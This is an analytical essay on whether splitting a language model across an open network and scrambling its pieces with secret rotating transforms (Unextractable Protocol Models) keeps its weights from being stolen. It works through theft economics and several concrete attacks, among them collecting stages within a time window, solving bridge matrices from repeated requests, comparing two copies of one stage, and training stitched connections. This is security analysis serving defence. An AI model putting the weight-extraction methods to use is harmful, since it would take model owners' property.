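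A $100 million model with a protection ratio of 0.6 costs $60 million to steal on the day of its release. If the cost of training an equal model falls sixfold per year, it drops below $60 million after about three and a half months and reaches about $17 million after a year. Once retraining is cheaper than theft, the network gains nothing from stronger protection.

The thief may benefit from some of the same progress. Better training data and better methods for adjusting weights would also make it cheaper to fit the stolen pieces together. A better architecture would not help, because the architecture of the stolen pieces is already set. If every improvement carried over, theft would cost $10 million after a year and still be cheaper than retraining.

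The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It rests on an estimate of k from only 12 models, and Ho and colleagues get anything from no fall to a fiftyfold fall depending on which Llama generation they use. They also leave out distilled models to isolate the effect of the final training run, but a rival trying to match an existing model has no reason to avoid distillation.

A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, measures something closer to what a rival would pay. For each level of capability, it finds the models that reached that level with record-low training compute, and calculates how fast the record fell between 2023 and 2025. Averaging the results across levels gives a 60-fold fall per year by one method and 16-fold by another. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

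| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Cost of retraining a $100 million model after a year | Retraining costs less than $60 million after | Retraining costs less than $10 million after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $50 million | 9 months | 40 months |
| 6-fold | $17 million | 3.4 months | 15 months |
| 20-fold | $5 million | 2 months | 9 months |

The last column shows a problem with the 0.1 threshold. Long and colleagues count retraining among their scenarios, so E can never exceed the cost of retraining as a share of the original training cost. If the cost of retraining falls sixfold a year, E drops below 0.1 in about 15 months, even if nobody steals the weights.

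The faster estimates may be too high. A commenter on the post pointed out that newer models are more likely to be tuned to do well on tests. The author also warns that the method is very sensitive to unusual models, although leaving out two suspect ones only lowered the higher estimate from about 60-fold to 44-fold and didn't change the lower one. The compute needed seems to have fallen 30,000-fold in a year at one level of capability, but only twofold at another. Newer models also save on training by reasoning for longer before they answer, which moves some of the cost to serving. In the post's comparison of two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart, the newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests, but it was more expensive to use because its answers were much longer.

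Training efficiency may also improve more slowly for small models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments in which the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gave a 6-fold saving in compute over its predecessor in a run of about 10¹⁵ operations, and a 28-fold saving at 10¹⁷. If other improvements follow this pattern, the cost of replicating a small model will fall more slowly than that of a big one, although there is much less to protect.

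### Four ways to get the model

Someone who wants to use the network's model can buy access, train an equivalent, steal a copy or imitate the model from its answers. They will buy access only if it is the cheapest of the four, so the costs of the other three limit what the network can charge.

To break even, a rival who resells the model must charge its serving cost per token plus the cost of obtaining the model divided by the number of tokens it sells. In the earlier pricing example, the model cost $100 million, sales were 50 trillion tokens, and the rival could serve a million tokens for $1. The network spent $2 per million tokens on serving and needed to charge $4.

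| How the rival gets an equal model | Cost of getting it | Lowest price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it when the network does | $100 million | $3.00 |
| Steals it at a ratio of 0.6 | $60 million | $2.20 |
| Trains it a year later | $17 million | $1.34 |
| Steals it at a ratio of 0.1 | $10 million | $1.20 |
| Downloads a free equivalent | Nothing | $1.00 |

The same formula applies to imitation, but the cost of querying the model and training the imitator replaces the cost of theft. Imitation can push the price down no matter how well the network protects its weights.

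If the network could also serve at $1, it could recover at most what its cheapest rival has to spend. At a ratio of 0.6, that is $60 million of its $100 million. At 0.1, it is $10 million, and the trainers lose the other $90 million. A ratio of 0.1 may keep out individuals, but a single company with $10 million is enough to hold the price at $1.20.

In practice, a thief would want to do better than break even, because the network can cut its price in response. Suppose serving a million tokens costs the network $2, and a thief has just spent $60 million on a copy. The network can't recover what it spent on training, so it would rather cut its price to just above $2 than lose its customers. The thief must then charge less than about $2 and earns at most $1 per million tokens. On 50 trillion tokens that is $50 million, which doesn't cover the theft, so a thief who foresees the price cut won't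 attempt it. At a ratio of 0.1, the same thief would make up to $40 million. Theft stops being profitable at a ratio of 0.5 in this example, but that threshold depends on how much cheaper the thief's machines are, which the ratio doesn't include.

A price cut is less of a threat to a company that wants a copy for its own staff. It saves $3 per million tokens by running the model itself for $1 instead of paying the network $4. At a ratio of 0.6, theft pays off only after 20 trillion tokens, which few companies would use, compared with 3.3 trillion at a ratio of 0.1. A high ratio therefore protects well against private copying, which was one of Long's main worries.

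### When a rival is free

Once an equal model is freely available and the price has fallen to $1, a network that spends $2 on serving cannot even cover its running costs.

Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Some open-model developers stay this close while spending far less on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than two of the Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined.

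In SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, the gap opens whenever a leading company makes an advance, such as teaching models to reason, and closes again as others work out how it was done. A network that made such an advance might have longer than the four-month average before others caught up, while one that only applied known methods well would probably have less.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observes that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar test scores. Customers might pay a premium for that, so a free open model with similar scores removes most of an exclusive model's value, but not all. Interconnects also notes that many companies would gladly switch to a much cheaper open model that did the job, which limits that premium.

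If a network did train a frontier model and sold its 50 trillion tokens evenly over a year, but an equally good free model appeared after four months, it would have to recover $100 million from the first 17 trillion tokens. That would require a price of $8 per million tokens, including $6 for training. The network would need only half that price if the weights stayed exclusive and no free rival appeared. A network whose model is already four months behind the frontier has to compete with an equally good free model from its first day.

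A network could avoid competing with free models by training a specialised model that nobody is likely to give away, such as one for a particular branch of engineering. But specialised models are usually cheap to train. If the model costs $1 million, a competitor in the same industry could obtain it for $600,000 even at a ratio of 0.6.

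## Splitting the model and changing its pieces over time

Splitting a model into stages does little to stop a patient thief if the weights stay fixed, because the thief can leave and rejoin under new names until they have copied every stage. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack, after the general term for one person posing as many people.

### How long the thief has to wait

Suppose a network has S stages with R replicas of each, which makes RS places to fill. It fills them at random from a large pool of nodes and reshuffles them at every time step. A thief owns a share p of the pool. The thief's chance of success follows in four steps:

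1. Any given place goes to somebody else with probability 1 − p, so the thief misses all R replicas of a particular stage with probability (1 − p)^R.
2. The thief keeps missing that stage for T time steps in a row with probability (1 − p)^(RT).
3. The chance of having copied it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^(RT).
4. The thief needs all S stages, which has a probability of [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S.

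In a network with 32 stages and 10 replicas of each, a thief who controls 0.1% of the nodes holds, on average, about a third of one of the 320 places at any moment.

| Time steps | Chance of having copied a particular stage | Chance of having copied all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 4 in 10 million |
| 200 | 86% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 20% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 81% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

Long and colleagues also give a shortcut, (pRT)^S, but it only works when pRT is far below 1. In this example, pRT reaches 1 after 100 steps, so the shortcut would put the chance of success at 100%, when the real chance is 4 in 10 million.

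The thief has an even chance of collecting every stage after about 384 steps. Splitting the model more finely adds little delay, because the thief looks for all the missing stages at the same time. With 64 stages, reaching an even chance takes about 453 steps. Halving the number of replicas doubles the time to 768 steps, but leaves the network with fewer spares when machines drop out.

How long this takes depends on how quickly the thief can get a new place. The 384 steps take 16 days at one place an hour, or just over a year at one a day. A real network would not reshuffle every node at every step. Long and colleagues suggest letting nodes keep their stage once they have one, so that a thief has to leave and queue again for each attempt. That slows the attack, but the thief can keep trying for as long as the model earns money, which could be a year.

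### Folding in a secret transform

Long and colleagues therefore propose to keep changing the stages, so that pieces copied at different times no longer fit. They call the result an Unextractable Protocol Model (UPM). At each boundary between two stages, the procedure is:

1. Insert an identity matrix between the stages. Multiplying by it changes nothing, like multiplying a number by 1.
2. The node with the first stage picks a random matrix T that has an inverse, T⁻¹, and writes the identity as T × T⁻¹. It sends the pair to the node with the second stage.
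3. The first node multiplies the last weight matrix of its stage, V, by T. The second node multiplies T⁻¹ by the first weight matrix of its own stage, U.
4. Both nodes delete T. Some time later, for example after 30 seconds, they repeat the procedure with a new random matrix, on top of the earlier ones.

The product of the two matrices is now VT × T⁻¹U, which equals the original VU, so the model gives the same answers as before. But the matrices in both stages have changed, and so have the activations that pass between them.

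A model with two activations is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the numbers (1, 2) reach the last matrix of the first stage, V = [1 1; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows. The result, (1, 3), goes to the second stage, whose first matrix, U = [2 0; 1 1], turns it into (5, 3). The network then applies two transforms in sequence. T₁ = [0 1; −1 0] is a quarter turn, and T₂ = [0 1; 1 0] swaps the two numbers.

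| Pieces used | First stage's matrix | Numbers passed on | Second stage's matrix | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from before the transforms | [1 1; 0 1] | (1, 3) | [2 0; 1 1] | (5, 3) |
| Both from after T₁ | [−1 1; −1 0] | (−3, 1) | [−1 −1; 2 0] | (5, 3) |
| Both from after T₂ | [1 −1; 0 −1] | (1, −3) | [2 0; −1 −1] | (5, 3) |
| First stage from before T₁, second from after T₂ | [1 1; 0 1] | (1, 3) | [2 0; −1 −1] | (−1, −3) |

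The last row shows what the thief gets from two thefts at different times. To repair it, the thief needs T₁ × T₂ = [1 0; 0 −1], which flips the sign of the second number. Long and colleagues call this product the bridge matrix. Placed between the two stages, it turns (1, 3) into (1, −3), and the output is (5, 3) again. A thief who joined the second stage in time for T₂ knows that transform but not T₁, which was applied between the thefts. The thief might be able to guess four numbers, but in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the bridge matrix has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million numbers.

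If only one transform separates the two thefts, the thief doesn't have to guess the bridge matrix, because it is the transform that the second node receives. Long and colleagues therefore make newcomers wait two time steps before getting a stage. With a transform every 30 seconds, the wait is one minute, and they expect the network to need that time for identity checks anyway.

The scheme also relies on nodes deleting the transforms, and nobody can check that a stranger's machine has done so. For any replica of one stage to work with any replica of the next, they must all use the same transform T. With 10 replicas of each stage, 20 nodes receive it.

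### Fitting the transforms into a language model

To hide a transform, the network must multiply it into a weight matrix. If a stage ends with some other operation, the network can add an identity matrix there and multiply the transforms into that. It can do this on only one side of a boundary, because if both sides used added matrices, a thief could discard them and keep the original weights.

In a plain stack of layers, the transforms at the front of a stage affect only its first matrices, and those at the back affect only its last. Long and colleagues call this partial incompatibility. A thief who copies such a stage on Monday and again on Friday can combine Monday's front half with Friday's back half. The combined stage fits Monday's version of the previous stage and Friday's version of the next one, so the thief can repair the model one boundary at a time.

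Transformers prevent this because they contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. Different transforms scramble the input at the front of the stage and the output at the back, so adding the two directly would produce nonsense. The stage therefore needs an extra matrix, Q, to convert the input. At every time step, the nodes replace Q with A⁻¹ × Q × B, where A is the new transform at the front and B is the new one at the back.

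Because Q depends on both boundaries, a thief can't split the stage into halves. Long and colleagues call this full incompatibility. Each stage works only with neighbours from about the same time, and those work only with their own neighbours, so the thief has to copy every stage within three consecutive time steps. A transformer layer has two skip connections, one around the part that compares tokens and one around the part that processes each token separately, so it gets two Q matrices with an additional transform between them.

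Normalisation takes more work. Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides each token's activations by their overall size and then multiplies each activation by a learned factor. The network can multiply the learned factors into the next weight matrix in advance. The overall size is harder to handle because a transform may change it, and the stage would then divide by the wrong number.

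Long and colleagues work around this by adding another matrix that cancels the accumulated transforms. The stage uses this matrix only to measure the size. The matrix starts out as a random rotation, which hides the transforms and leaves the size unchanged. If it started out as the identity, anyone who read it could work out all the transforms so far.

### Rotations and rounding errors

Long and colleagues favour random orthogonal matrices for the transforms, which rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them. They draw the matrices uniformly, so none is more likely than another and a thief has no pattern to exploit. Each matrix is also easy to invert by flipping it along its diagonal. In a test on random weights, the transformed weights had a cosine similarity close to 0 with the originals, meaning they pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

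Orthogonal transforms also keep rounding errors small. Computers round the result of every multiplication, and later transforms can magnify the error. With orthogonal transforms, the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of transforms. If each transform instead stretches some directions 2% more than others, the worst-case error grows by 2% every time and is more than 10⁸⁰ times as large after 10,000 transforms.

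Even orthogonal transforms damage a model that stores each weight in 16 bits, as many do. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 of them to Llama 3.2 1B and to Qwen 2.5 0.5B. At 32-bit precision, perplexity changed by less than 0.01. In both 16-bit formats they tried, errors built up until the models were unusable.

To keep rounding errors from building up, each node stores a high-precision copy of its stage on disk. The node applies every transform to that copy and then rounds it to make a fresh working copy for the GPU, so each working copy goes through the coarse 16-bit rounding only once. With this change, perplexity stayed stable at every precision through all 10,000 transforms.

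At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover only three and a half days, while a model that serves customers for a year would go through about a million. The method should still work over that time, because the worst-case error for the high-precision copy would rise only from about one part in a million to one in 10,000.

### Training with Muon but not Adam

Transforms also affect training. The optimiser is the rule for adjusting the weights, and it uses gradients, which give the direction each weight should move. When a transform rotates the weights, the gradients rotate with them. Most optimisers also store information about past gradients, and a node has to rotate this too, or the next adjustment will go in the wrong direction.

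This is possible with Muon, an optimiser that stores only a running average of the gradients. It fails with Adam, a widely used alternative that also stores an average of their squares, because squaring loses the signs. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have the squares (1, 1), but after a 45-degree rotation their squares are (0, 2) and (2, 0) respectively. A node can't work out from the stored squares (1, 1) which result is correct.

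Long and colleagues used Muon to train three sizes of a modernised GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with RMSNorm. The smallest had 124 million weights. Each model trained on 1.9 billion tokens of web text, with a transform every half a million tokens, about 3,800 in all. The final losses were 3.27, 3.26 and 3.17 with orthogonal transforms, compared with 3.28, 3.26 and 3.16 for ordinary training.

Transforms that stretched or shrank the activations by up to 1% did no harm either. With changes of up to 10%, the losses rose to 3.66, 3.74 and 4.48. The largest model was affected most, so pure rotations would be the safer choice for training a much bigger one.

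### What the transforms cost

Long and colleagues estimate that a transform every 30 seconds adds about 3% in time, 0.1% in bandwidth and 10% in GPU memory while a model is serving requests. The estimate is for Llama 3.2 1B on an A100, a data-centre chip, with four texts of 1,024 tokens in each batch.

The 3% doesn't match the time Long and colleagues give for a transform, about 0.05 seconds, which is 0.17% of the 30 seconds between transforms. The most likely explanation is that 0.05 seconds is the time for one layer, although they don't say so. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, so transforming all of them would take 0.8 seconds, or 2.7% of the interval.

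The slowdown is probably greater than 3%, because that figure covers only the time spent applying transforms. Each layer also gains four matrices, two for the skip connections and two for the RMSNorm workaround, which add roughly 20% to its weights. The layer has to multiply every token by these matrices, so its arithmetic should also rise by about 20%. A network that used only orthogonal transforms could avoid half of this increase by leaving out the two RMSNorm matrices, because these transforms never change the size of the activations.

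The bandwidth figure assumes a busy network. A transform for this model contains half as many numbers as the activations for one batch, so an overhead of 0.1% implies about 500 batches every 30 seconds. The percentage would be higher on a quieter network, but sending the transforms takes only about 4.5 megabits a second for each boundary at 32-bit precision.

Transforms take more bandwidth and computing time in wider models. The model that Pluralis trained in May 2026 has 5,120 activations per token instead of 2,048. A transform every 30 seconds would take 28 megabits a second, a seventh of the slowest connection that Pluralis accepted. Nearly all of the 0.05 seconds is spent generating the random matrix, which would take about 16 times as long because the work grows with the cube of the width. This step also uses 64-bit arithmetic, at which gaming cards are much slower than an A100. Nodes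 could save time by preparing matrices in advance. They could save bandwidth by sending the short random seed used to generate a matrix instead of the matrix, but the receiver would then have to regenerate the matrix.

The overhead is lower in training. Long and colleagues report that applying a transform every 100 training steps adds 1.6% to training time and less than 1% to memory use, though transforms were probably much more frequent in the GPT-2 test.

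Long and colleagues presented UPMs at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They ran all their experiments on a single machine that simulated the network, so they did not measure delays between real nodes. They acknowledge that they left out side-channel attacks, in which a thief learns secrets from clues such as timing.

### What Pluralis' public runs protected

Pluralis lists three public training runs, and there is no sign that any of them used UPMs. The first, Node0 in September 2025, covered 36.6 billion tokens. The best documented run, in May 2026, trained Pluralis-8B. That run used AdamW, a version of Adam, so it could not have used the transforms as Long and colleagues designed them. *Agora*, the technical report on the run, mentions UPMs only as an extension of the basic approach.

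The company protected Pluralis-8B mainly by keeping part of the model to itself. The model had 32 layers in seven stages, with six layers each in the first and last stages and four in each of the five middle stages. Outside contributors could join only the middle stages. Someone who collected all five would have had 20 of the 32 layers, without the parts that turn text into activations and activations back into text.

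Pluralis, which supplied a large share of the computing power, had the whole model. After opening the run to the public, the company kept eight of its own nodes on the first stage, four on each middle stage and 16 on the last. Its paper *Agora* acknowledges that the run "was not decentralized".

The middle stages had little protection. Newcomers downloaded a saved copy of a stage while still in the queue, before doing any work. The server that assigned the stages could also give returning contributors a stage they hadn't seen. Of the 208 clients admitted, 106 were admitted more than once. If the server had in effect picked stages at random, a thief would have needed 11.4 admissions on average to see all five middle stages. At the median wait of 5.8 hours, that is about three days of queueing, or less for someone with several machines.

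The copies might even have fitted together without further work. Pluralis saved a new version every 500 training steps, or about every eight hours, so two stages downloaded within the same eight hours would usually have come from nearly the same point in training. But few people had a reason to try combining them, since anyone could have repeated the whole run for about $53,000.

Adding UPMs to this system would require changing how newcomers join, as well as the optimiser. A newcomer in the May run started from a saved copy that could be hours old, and caught up over 400 training steps by receiving 5% of the stage's averaged weights at a time. Under UPMs, an old copy would no longer fit the rest of the model.

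Even a new copy could go out of date during the download. A middle stage was about 29 gigabits, which takes 41 seconds to download on the median contributor's connection and 145 seconds on the slowest one allowed. At the pace of the May run, a transform every 100 training steps would leave nearly an hour and a half for the download. That is enough time to fetch a stage but not to catch up over 400 steps, so the network would need another way to bring newcomers up to date without revealing the transforms they had missed.

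Compression is another obstacle. To save bandwidth, an Agora node subtracts fixed token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) from its activations before sending them, and the receiver adds them back. Every node has these embeddings. Under UPMs, the nodes would need a version scrambled to match the current transforms, and a node with both versions could probably calculate the transforms by comparing them.

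Pluralis has since redesigned the system. Pluralis Research's *Training Architecture* describes a version in which nodes send activations directly to each other and a central server run by the company tracks where each node is. The model is still split into fixed stages, and the document doesn't mention transforms. Each node announces itself under a name that includes its stage, such as "body1.0.1", whereas Long and colleagues assume that the network hides each node's stage.

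The optimiser may be the easiest part to change. Pluralis Research has found that models trained with the Muon optimiser develop the kind of weights that Agora's compression exploits. It has also built a variant called NuMuon, and models with billions of weights compress better when trained with it.

UPMs also need a way to check participants' work, because a node that folded one matrix into its piece of the model and sent its neighbour a different one would break the model at that boundary. Pluralis Research's *ICML Workshop* lists this kind of verification among the hard open problems for networks in which no participant can ever obtain a full copy of the model. Pluralis Research's *Overview* of Agora leaves for future work defences against participants who try to disrupt training.

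## What it would take to steal a model whose pieces keep changing

Transforms make stages copied at different times incompatible. A thief can still try to collect every stage quickly, calculate the missing bridge matrices, or train the mismatched stages until they fit together. Long and colleagues examined all three attacks and judged them impractical. Their reasoning is fair for the attacks as they set them up, but they left some less demanding versions untested.

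### Collecting every stage in 90 seconds

The thief has three consecutive steps to copy every stage, because the thief can use the transforms that come with the stages to convert stages copied in the first and third steps to match those from the second. With a transform every 30 seconds, the thief has 90 seconds to copy the whole model.

With S stages, R replicas of each, a thief's share p and a full reshuffle at every step, as before, the chance of success over T steps follows like this:

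1. Three steps give the thief 3R chances at each stage. The thief misses a particular stage every time with probability (1 − p)^(3R).
2. The chance of getting all S stages in the same three steps is (1 − (1 − p)^(3R))^S.
3. There are T − 2 sets of three consecutive steps, so the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − (1 − (1 − p)^(3R))^S)^(T − 2).

The formula treats these sets as independent, although neighbouring ones share two steps. That overstates the risk, by a factor of about three at most. For a model with 32 stages and a year of 30-second steps, it gives these results:

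| Thief's share of nodes | Replicas per stage | Chance in any three steps | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 2 in 10¹⁹ | 1 in 5 trillion |
| 2% | 10 | 1 in 91 billion | 1 in 86,000 |
| 3% | 10 | 1 in 13 million | 8% |
| 5% | 10 | 1 in 2,300 | Almost certain, with an even chance after 13 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 5 | Almost certain, with an even chance after a few minutes |

The risk rises steeply with the thief's share. A 2% share is almost useless, but a 5% share gives a 72% chance of success within a day. Long and colleagues advise keeping 3pR below about 0.2, which means a share under 0.7% with ten replicas and leaves a comfortable margin. But they also consider shares of up to 1% and up to 100 replicas realistic, and the last row of the table shows the result for a network with both.

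Replicas make the model more reliable but easier to steal. To keep the yearly risk of theft at 1%, a network with ten replicas has to keep any thief's share below 2.7%. With 100 replicas, the limit falls to 0.27%. Both limits amount to about nine places on average, so making the network ten times larger by adding replicas doesn't make the model harder to steal. Splitting the model into more stages does. With 64 stages and ten replicas, the limit is 4.5%, or about 29 places.

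Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and acknowledge that security weakens if many are not. An honest majority helps to check work, because honest replicas can outvote one that returns a wrong result. But it does not keep the weights secret, and a thief may have the model by the next day even if 95% of the nodes are honest.

### Keeping nodes at the same stage

A network can reduce these risks by letting each node keep its stage. Over three steps, the thief then gets one set of stages instead of three, so R replaces 3R in the formula. For a 5% share and ten replicas, the thief's chance of success in any three steps falls from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 5 trillion. Even if the thief got a new set of stages every 30 seconds, the chance over a year would be about 1 in 5 million.

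But this calculation assumes that the thief gives up all their stages before trying again. Long and colleagues make a similar assumption when they argue that an attacker would have to switch all their nodes at once. A thief with 32 nodes would do better to keep each node that lands on a new stage and send only the duplicates back to the queue. If the network assigns stages at random, the thief needs about 130 admissions on average to hold all 32 stages at the same time. They can then copy the whole model in one step.

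A thief with only two nodes can carry out a slower version of the attack. One node waits at the first stage while the other leaves and rejoins until it gets the second. The first node then leaves and rejoins until it gets the third, and so on. The node that stays sees every transform at both of its boundaries. If it saves them instead of deleting them, the thief can connect each new stage to the earlier ones.

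This takes about 1,000 admissions on average. That would take 17 hours with the one-minute wait per admission that Long and colleagues suggest, or eight months with the 5.8-hour median wait in Pluralis' May run. A long queue therefore protects the model only while many honest people are waiting in it.

Hiding the stage numbers doesn't prevent either attack. Neighbouring nodes receive the same random matrix for their shared boundary, so the thief can compare matrices to find out which of their nodes are neighbours.

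### Calculating the bridge matrix from activations

Activations can also reveal a bridge matrix. Suppose the thief has the first stage from Monday and the second from Friday, and the same text passed through the network on both days. If X is the table of activations that left the first stage on Monday, and X′ is the table that reached the second stage on Friday, then

X′ = X × T̂

where T̂ is the bridge matrix. The thief knows both tables and can solve for T̂.

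In the earlier two-number example, one input produced the activations (1, 3) before the transforms and (1, −3) afterwards. Another input, (1, 0), would produce (1, 1) before and (1, −1) afterwards. From these two pairs, the thief can work out that the bridge matrix flips the sign of the second number. For Llama 3.2 1B, the thief needs at least 2,048 sufficiently different activations, which roughly 1,500 words of text would supply. The calculation takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed for training.

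Long and colleagues consider the attack impractical because a network sends widely varied data through randomly chosen pipelines, so the same input is unlikely to reach the thief twice. That is reasonable during training, but once the model is on sale, the thief can also be a customer and send the same text on both days. With ten replicas, each request has a one in ten chance of passing through the thief's node, so 22 requests give a 90% chance that at least one does. At $4 per million tokens, those requests cost about 18 cents.

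The thief can also recognise the text when it arrives. A rotation changes the activations but not their sizes or the angles between them, so the same text produces the same pattern of angles under every rotation. The network could refuse repeated requests, but that would also block the many honest customers who send the same instructions every time.

Long and colleagues also consider a thief who forces the activations to match instead. This thief needs another node on both days, at the same stage or an earlier one. The node ignores its real input and sends activations based on the same made-up data each time.

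The proposed defence checks whether a node's activations follow a similar distribution to those from earlier steps and from other replicas of its stage. Crude fakes would probably fail this check, and the network could expel the node before a second attempt. But a thief could save activations from a real text and send those, which would look normal. The network would have to repeat some of the node's work to catch this. Neither check would stop a customer who sends the same text twice, because every node would be doing its work correctly.

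### Aligning activations from different texts

The thief may not need a repeated text. They can run Monday's first stage on public documents and compare its outputs with the activations that reached the second stage on Friday. Both sets come from the same model, so if the texts are similar enough, the two sets should have nearly the same shape, and the thief has to find the rotation that lines them up.

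Researchers have solved related problems with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) aligned the embeddings of different text models even though the sets shared no sentences. The method groups each set into clusters, matches the clusters by how similar they are to each other, then fits and refines a map between the sets. It needs about 60,000 samples and runs on an ordinary processor. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports a coarse match even between models for different kinds of data.

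Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, joined the early layers of one image classifier to the late layers of another. They searched for a rotation that aligned the two models' latent representations, without using any information about which points matched.

| Image test | Accuracy with known pairs | Accuracy without pairs |
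|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 34.5% | 31.2% |

Finding a good alignment took about an hour. For more complex embeddings, the method often still needed some known pairs.

UPMs should be easier to align in one respect. These researchers worked with separately trained models, whose clouds match only approximately, whereas with orthogonal transforms an exact rotation must exist. But nobody seems to have tried alignment on activations from the middle of a scrambled language model, and small errors at each of 31 boundaries could add up. Even a rough alignment would give the thief a much better starting point for further training.

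### Comparing two copies of one stage

A simpler calculation uses only the weights. While a model is serving customers, only the transforms change its stages, so a thief who copies the same stage on two different days can work out the combined transforms by comparing the copies.

In the two-number example, the transforms changed the second stage's matrix from [2 0; 1 1] to [2 0; −1 −1]. The second row changed sign, which reveals the bridge matrix. In a transformer, a stage's first matrices reveal the bridge at its front in the same way, and its last matrices reveal the bridge at its back.

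Collecting neighbouring stages in pairs undermines the protection that skip connections are supposed to add. Suppose a thief holds stages 1 and 2 together on Monday, and stages 2 and 3 together on Friday. By comparing the two copies of stage 2, the thief can work out how to convert Monday's pair to Friday's version, and then has three stages that fit together. The thief can repeat this with one pair at a time, and so no longer needs to collect the whole model within 90 seconds.

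Long and colleagues calculate the chance of collecting such pairs for networks without skip connections. If a = 1 − (1 − p)^(3R) is the chance of getting a particular stage within three steps, the thief collects every pair with a probability of about

(1 − (1 − a²)^(T − 2))^(S − 1)

With 32 stages, ten replicas and a reshuffle at every step, a thief who controls 0.1% of the nodes has an even chance of stealing the model within about a day and a half. Under the 90-second rule, the same thief would almost never succeed.

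This attack follows directly from the equations that Long and colleagues give for transformers, but they don't discuss or test it. They count it as a defence that returning nodes will often get their old stage back when few others are waiting, but this would give the thief the second copy. To prevent the attack, a network would have to stop anyone from seeing the same stage twice under different names, or also scramble the inside of each stage in other ways.

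The attack is less exact during training because the weights also change between copies. But the extra matrices that UPMs use for normalisation aren't trained, so they still reveal the combined transform at the front of the stage.

### Training the pieces to fit

A thief who can't calculate the bridge matrices can train the mismatched pieces instead. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, using both Meta's published weights and a version they had trained themselves on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They treated each of the model's 16 layers as a separate stage and combined layers from different steps, so that no layer fitted the next at any of the 15 boundaries.

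The combined models began with a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as a model with random weights. Long and colleagues then trained them on FineWeb and measured how much compute they needed to match the perplexity of a new model trained from scratch. Reaching a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% as much compute as training the new model. Reaching 17, which took the new model 20 billion tokens, took about 80% as much, so the stolen pieces were less useful to a thief who wanted a better model.

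The comparison is with the cost of training a new model on FineWeb, not with what Meta spent on Llama. If the owner trained a model on far more than 20 billion tokens, repairing it could cost a much smaller share of what the owner spent on training. But a similar perplexity wouldn't prove that the thief had recovered everything the model could do.

More seriously, this was probably not the strongest attack. Long and colleagues let training change all the model's weights, even though each layer was intact and only the connections between layers were wrong. With so many wrong connections, the best learning rate was close to the one for training from scratch, so training may have overwritten much of what the thief had stolen.

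### Training only the connections

The obvious alternative is to freeze the stolen layers and train only the 15 bridge matrices. Together, these contain 63 million numbers, equal to about 5% of the model's weight count. Long and colleagues do not report testing this.

Researchers who compare neural networks use a very similar technique called model stitching. They connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trainable layer. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), they typically freeze the original networks and train only this connecting layer.

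Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, found that image classifiers trained from different random starting points could be joined at any layer, with at most about 3% more errors. They did not train the whole combined network because it can then learn to do well whatever the early layers contain. In one of their tests, this approach failed to distinguish a trained network from a random one. The 60% figure has the same weakness, since it shows how much training one method needed but not how much useful knowledge the pieces still held.

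A connection can need very little training. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined pairs of language models of different sizes with a single matrix and an added constant. They trained each connection on two passes through 180,000 texts, or about 92 million tokens for most pairs. That is less than 1% of the 20 billion tokens in the Llama experiment.

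One combined model used the first half of a small GPT-2 and the second half of a medium one. It had a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model and 2.77 for the medium one. A similar combination of two Gemma models had a loss of 3.28, much worse than the originals' 2.52 and 2.36.

Chen and colleagues could run the same text through both models and train the connection to turn one set of activations into the other. A thief could do this only by getting the same text through the network twice, and could then calculate the bridge matrix directly. Without matching activations, the thief has to judge each connection by the model's final answers. This may work if one boundary is wrong, but 15 wrong boundaries would scramble the signal before it reached most of the connections.

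However, the thief's pieces all come from one model, so there is a way to connect them perfectly at every boundary. This isn't guaranteed for pieces of separately trained models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports that separately trained language models line up through simple maps only in their last one or two layers.

It is also unclear whether a more flexible connection would help. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a small nonlinear connection usually beat a plain matrix on image tasks, but a more flexible method that adjusted a whole layer often did worse than the small connection.

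The difficulty of repairing a stolen model also depends on how many boundaries are mismatched. Pluralis divided its 32-layer model into seven stages, which would leave six boundaries to repair instead of the 31 between individual layers. When Long and colleagues tried models with few mismatches, the best learning rate was closer to the one for adjusting a finished model. That suggests more of the stolen knowledge survives, but they don't report how much compute the repair took.

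A real pipeline could therefore have an excludability ratio well below 0.6. One could test this with little compute by freezing Llama's layers and training only the bridges, first with one mismatched boundary, then three, then all 15. Nobody appears to have published this test or any other independent attack on UPMs.

### Coalitions and rented machines

Long's original standard covered coalitions of any size. UPMs fall short of it because Long and colleagues assume that any coalition controls only a small fraction of the nodes.

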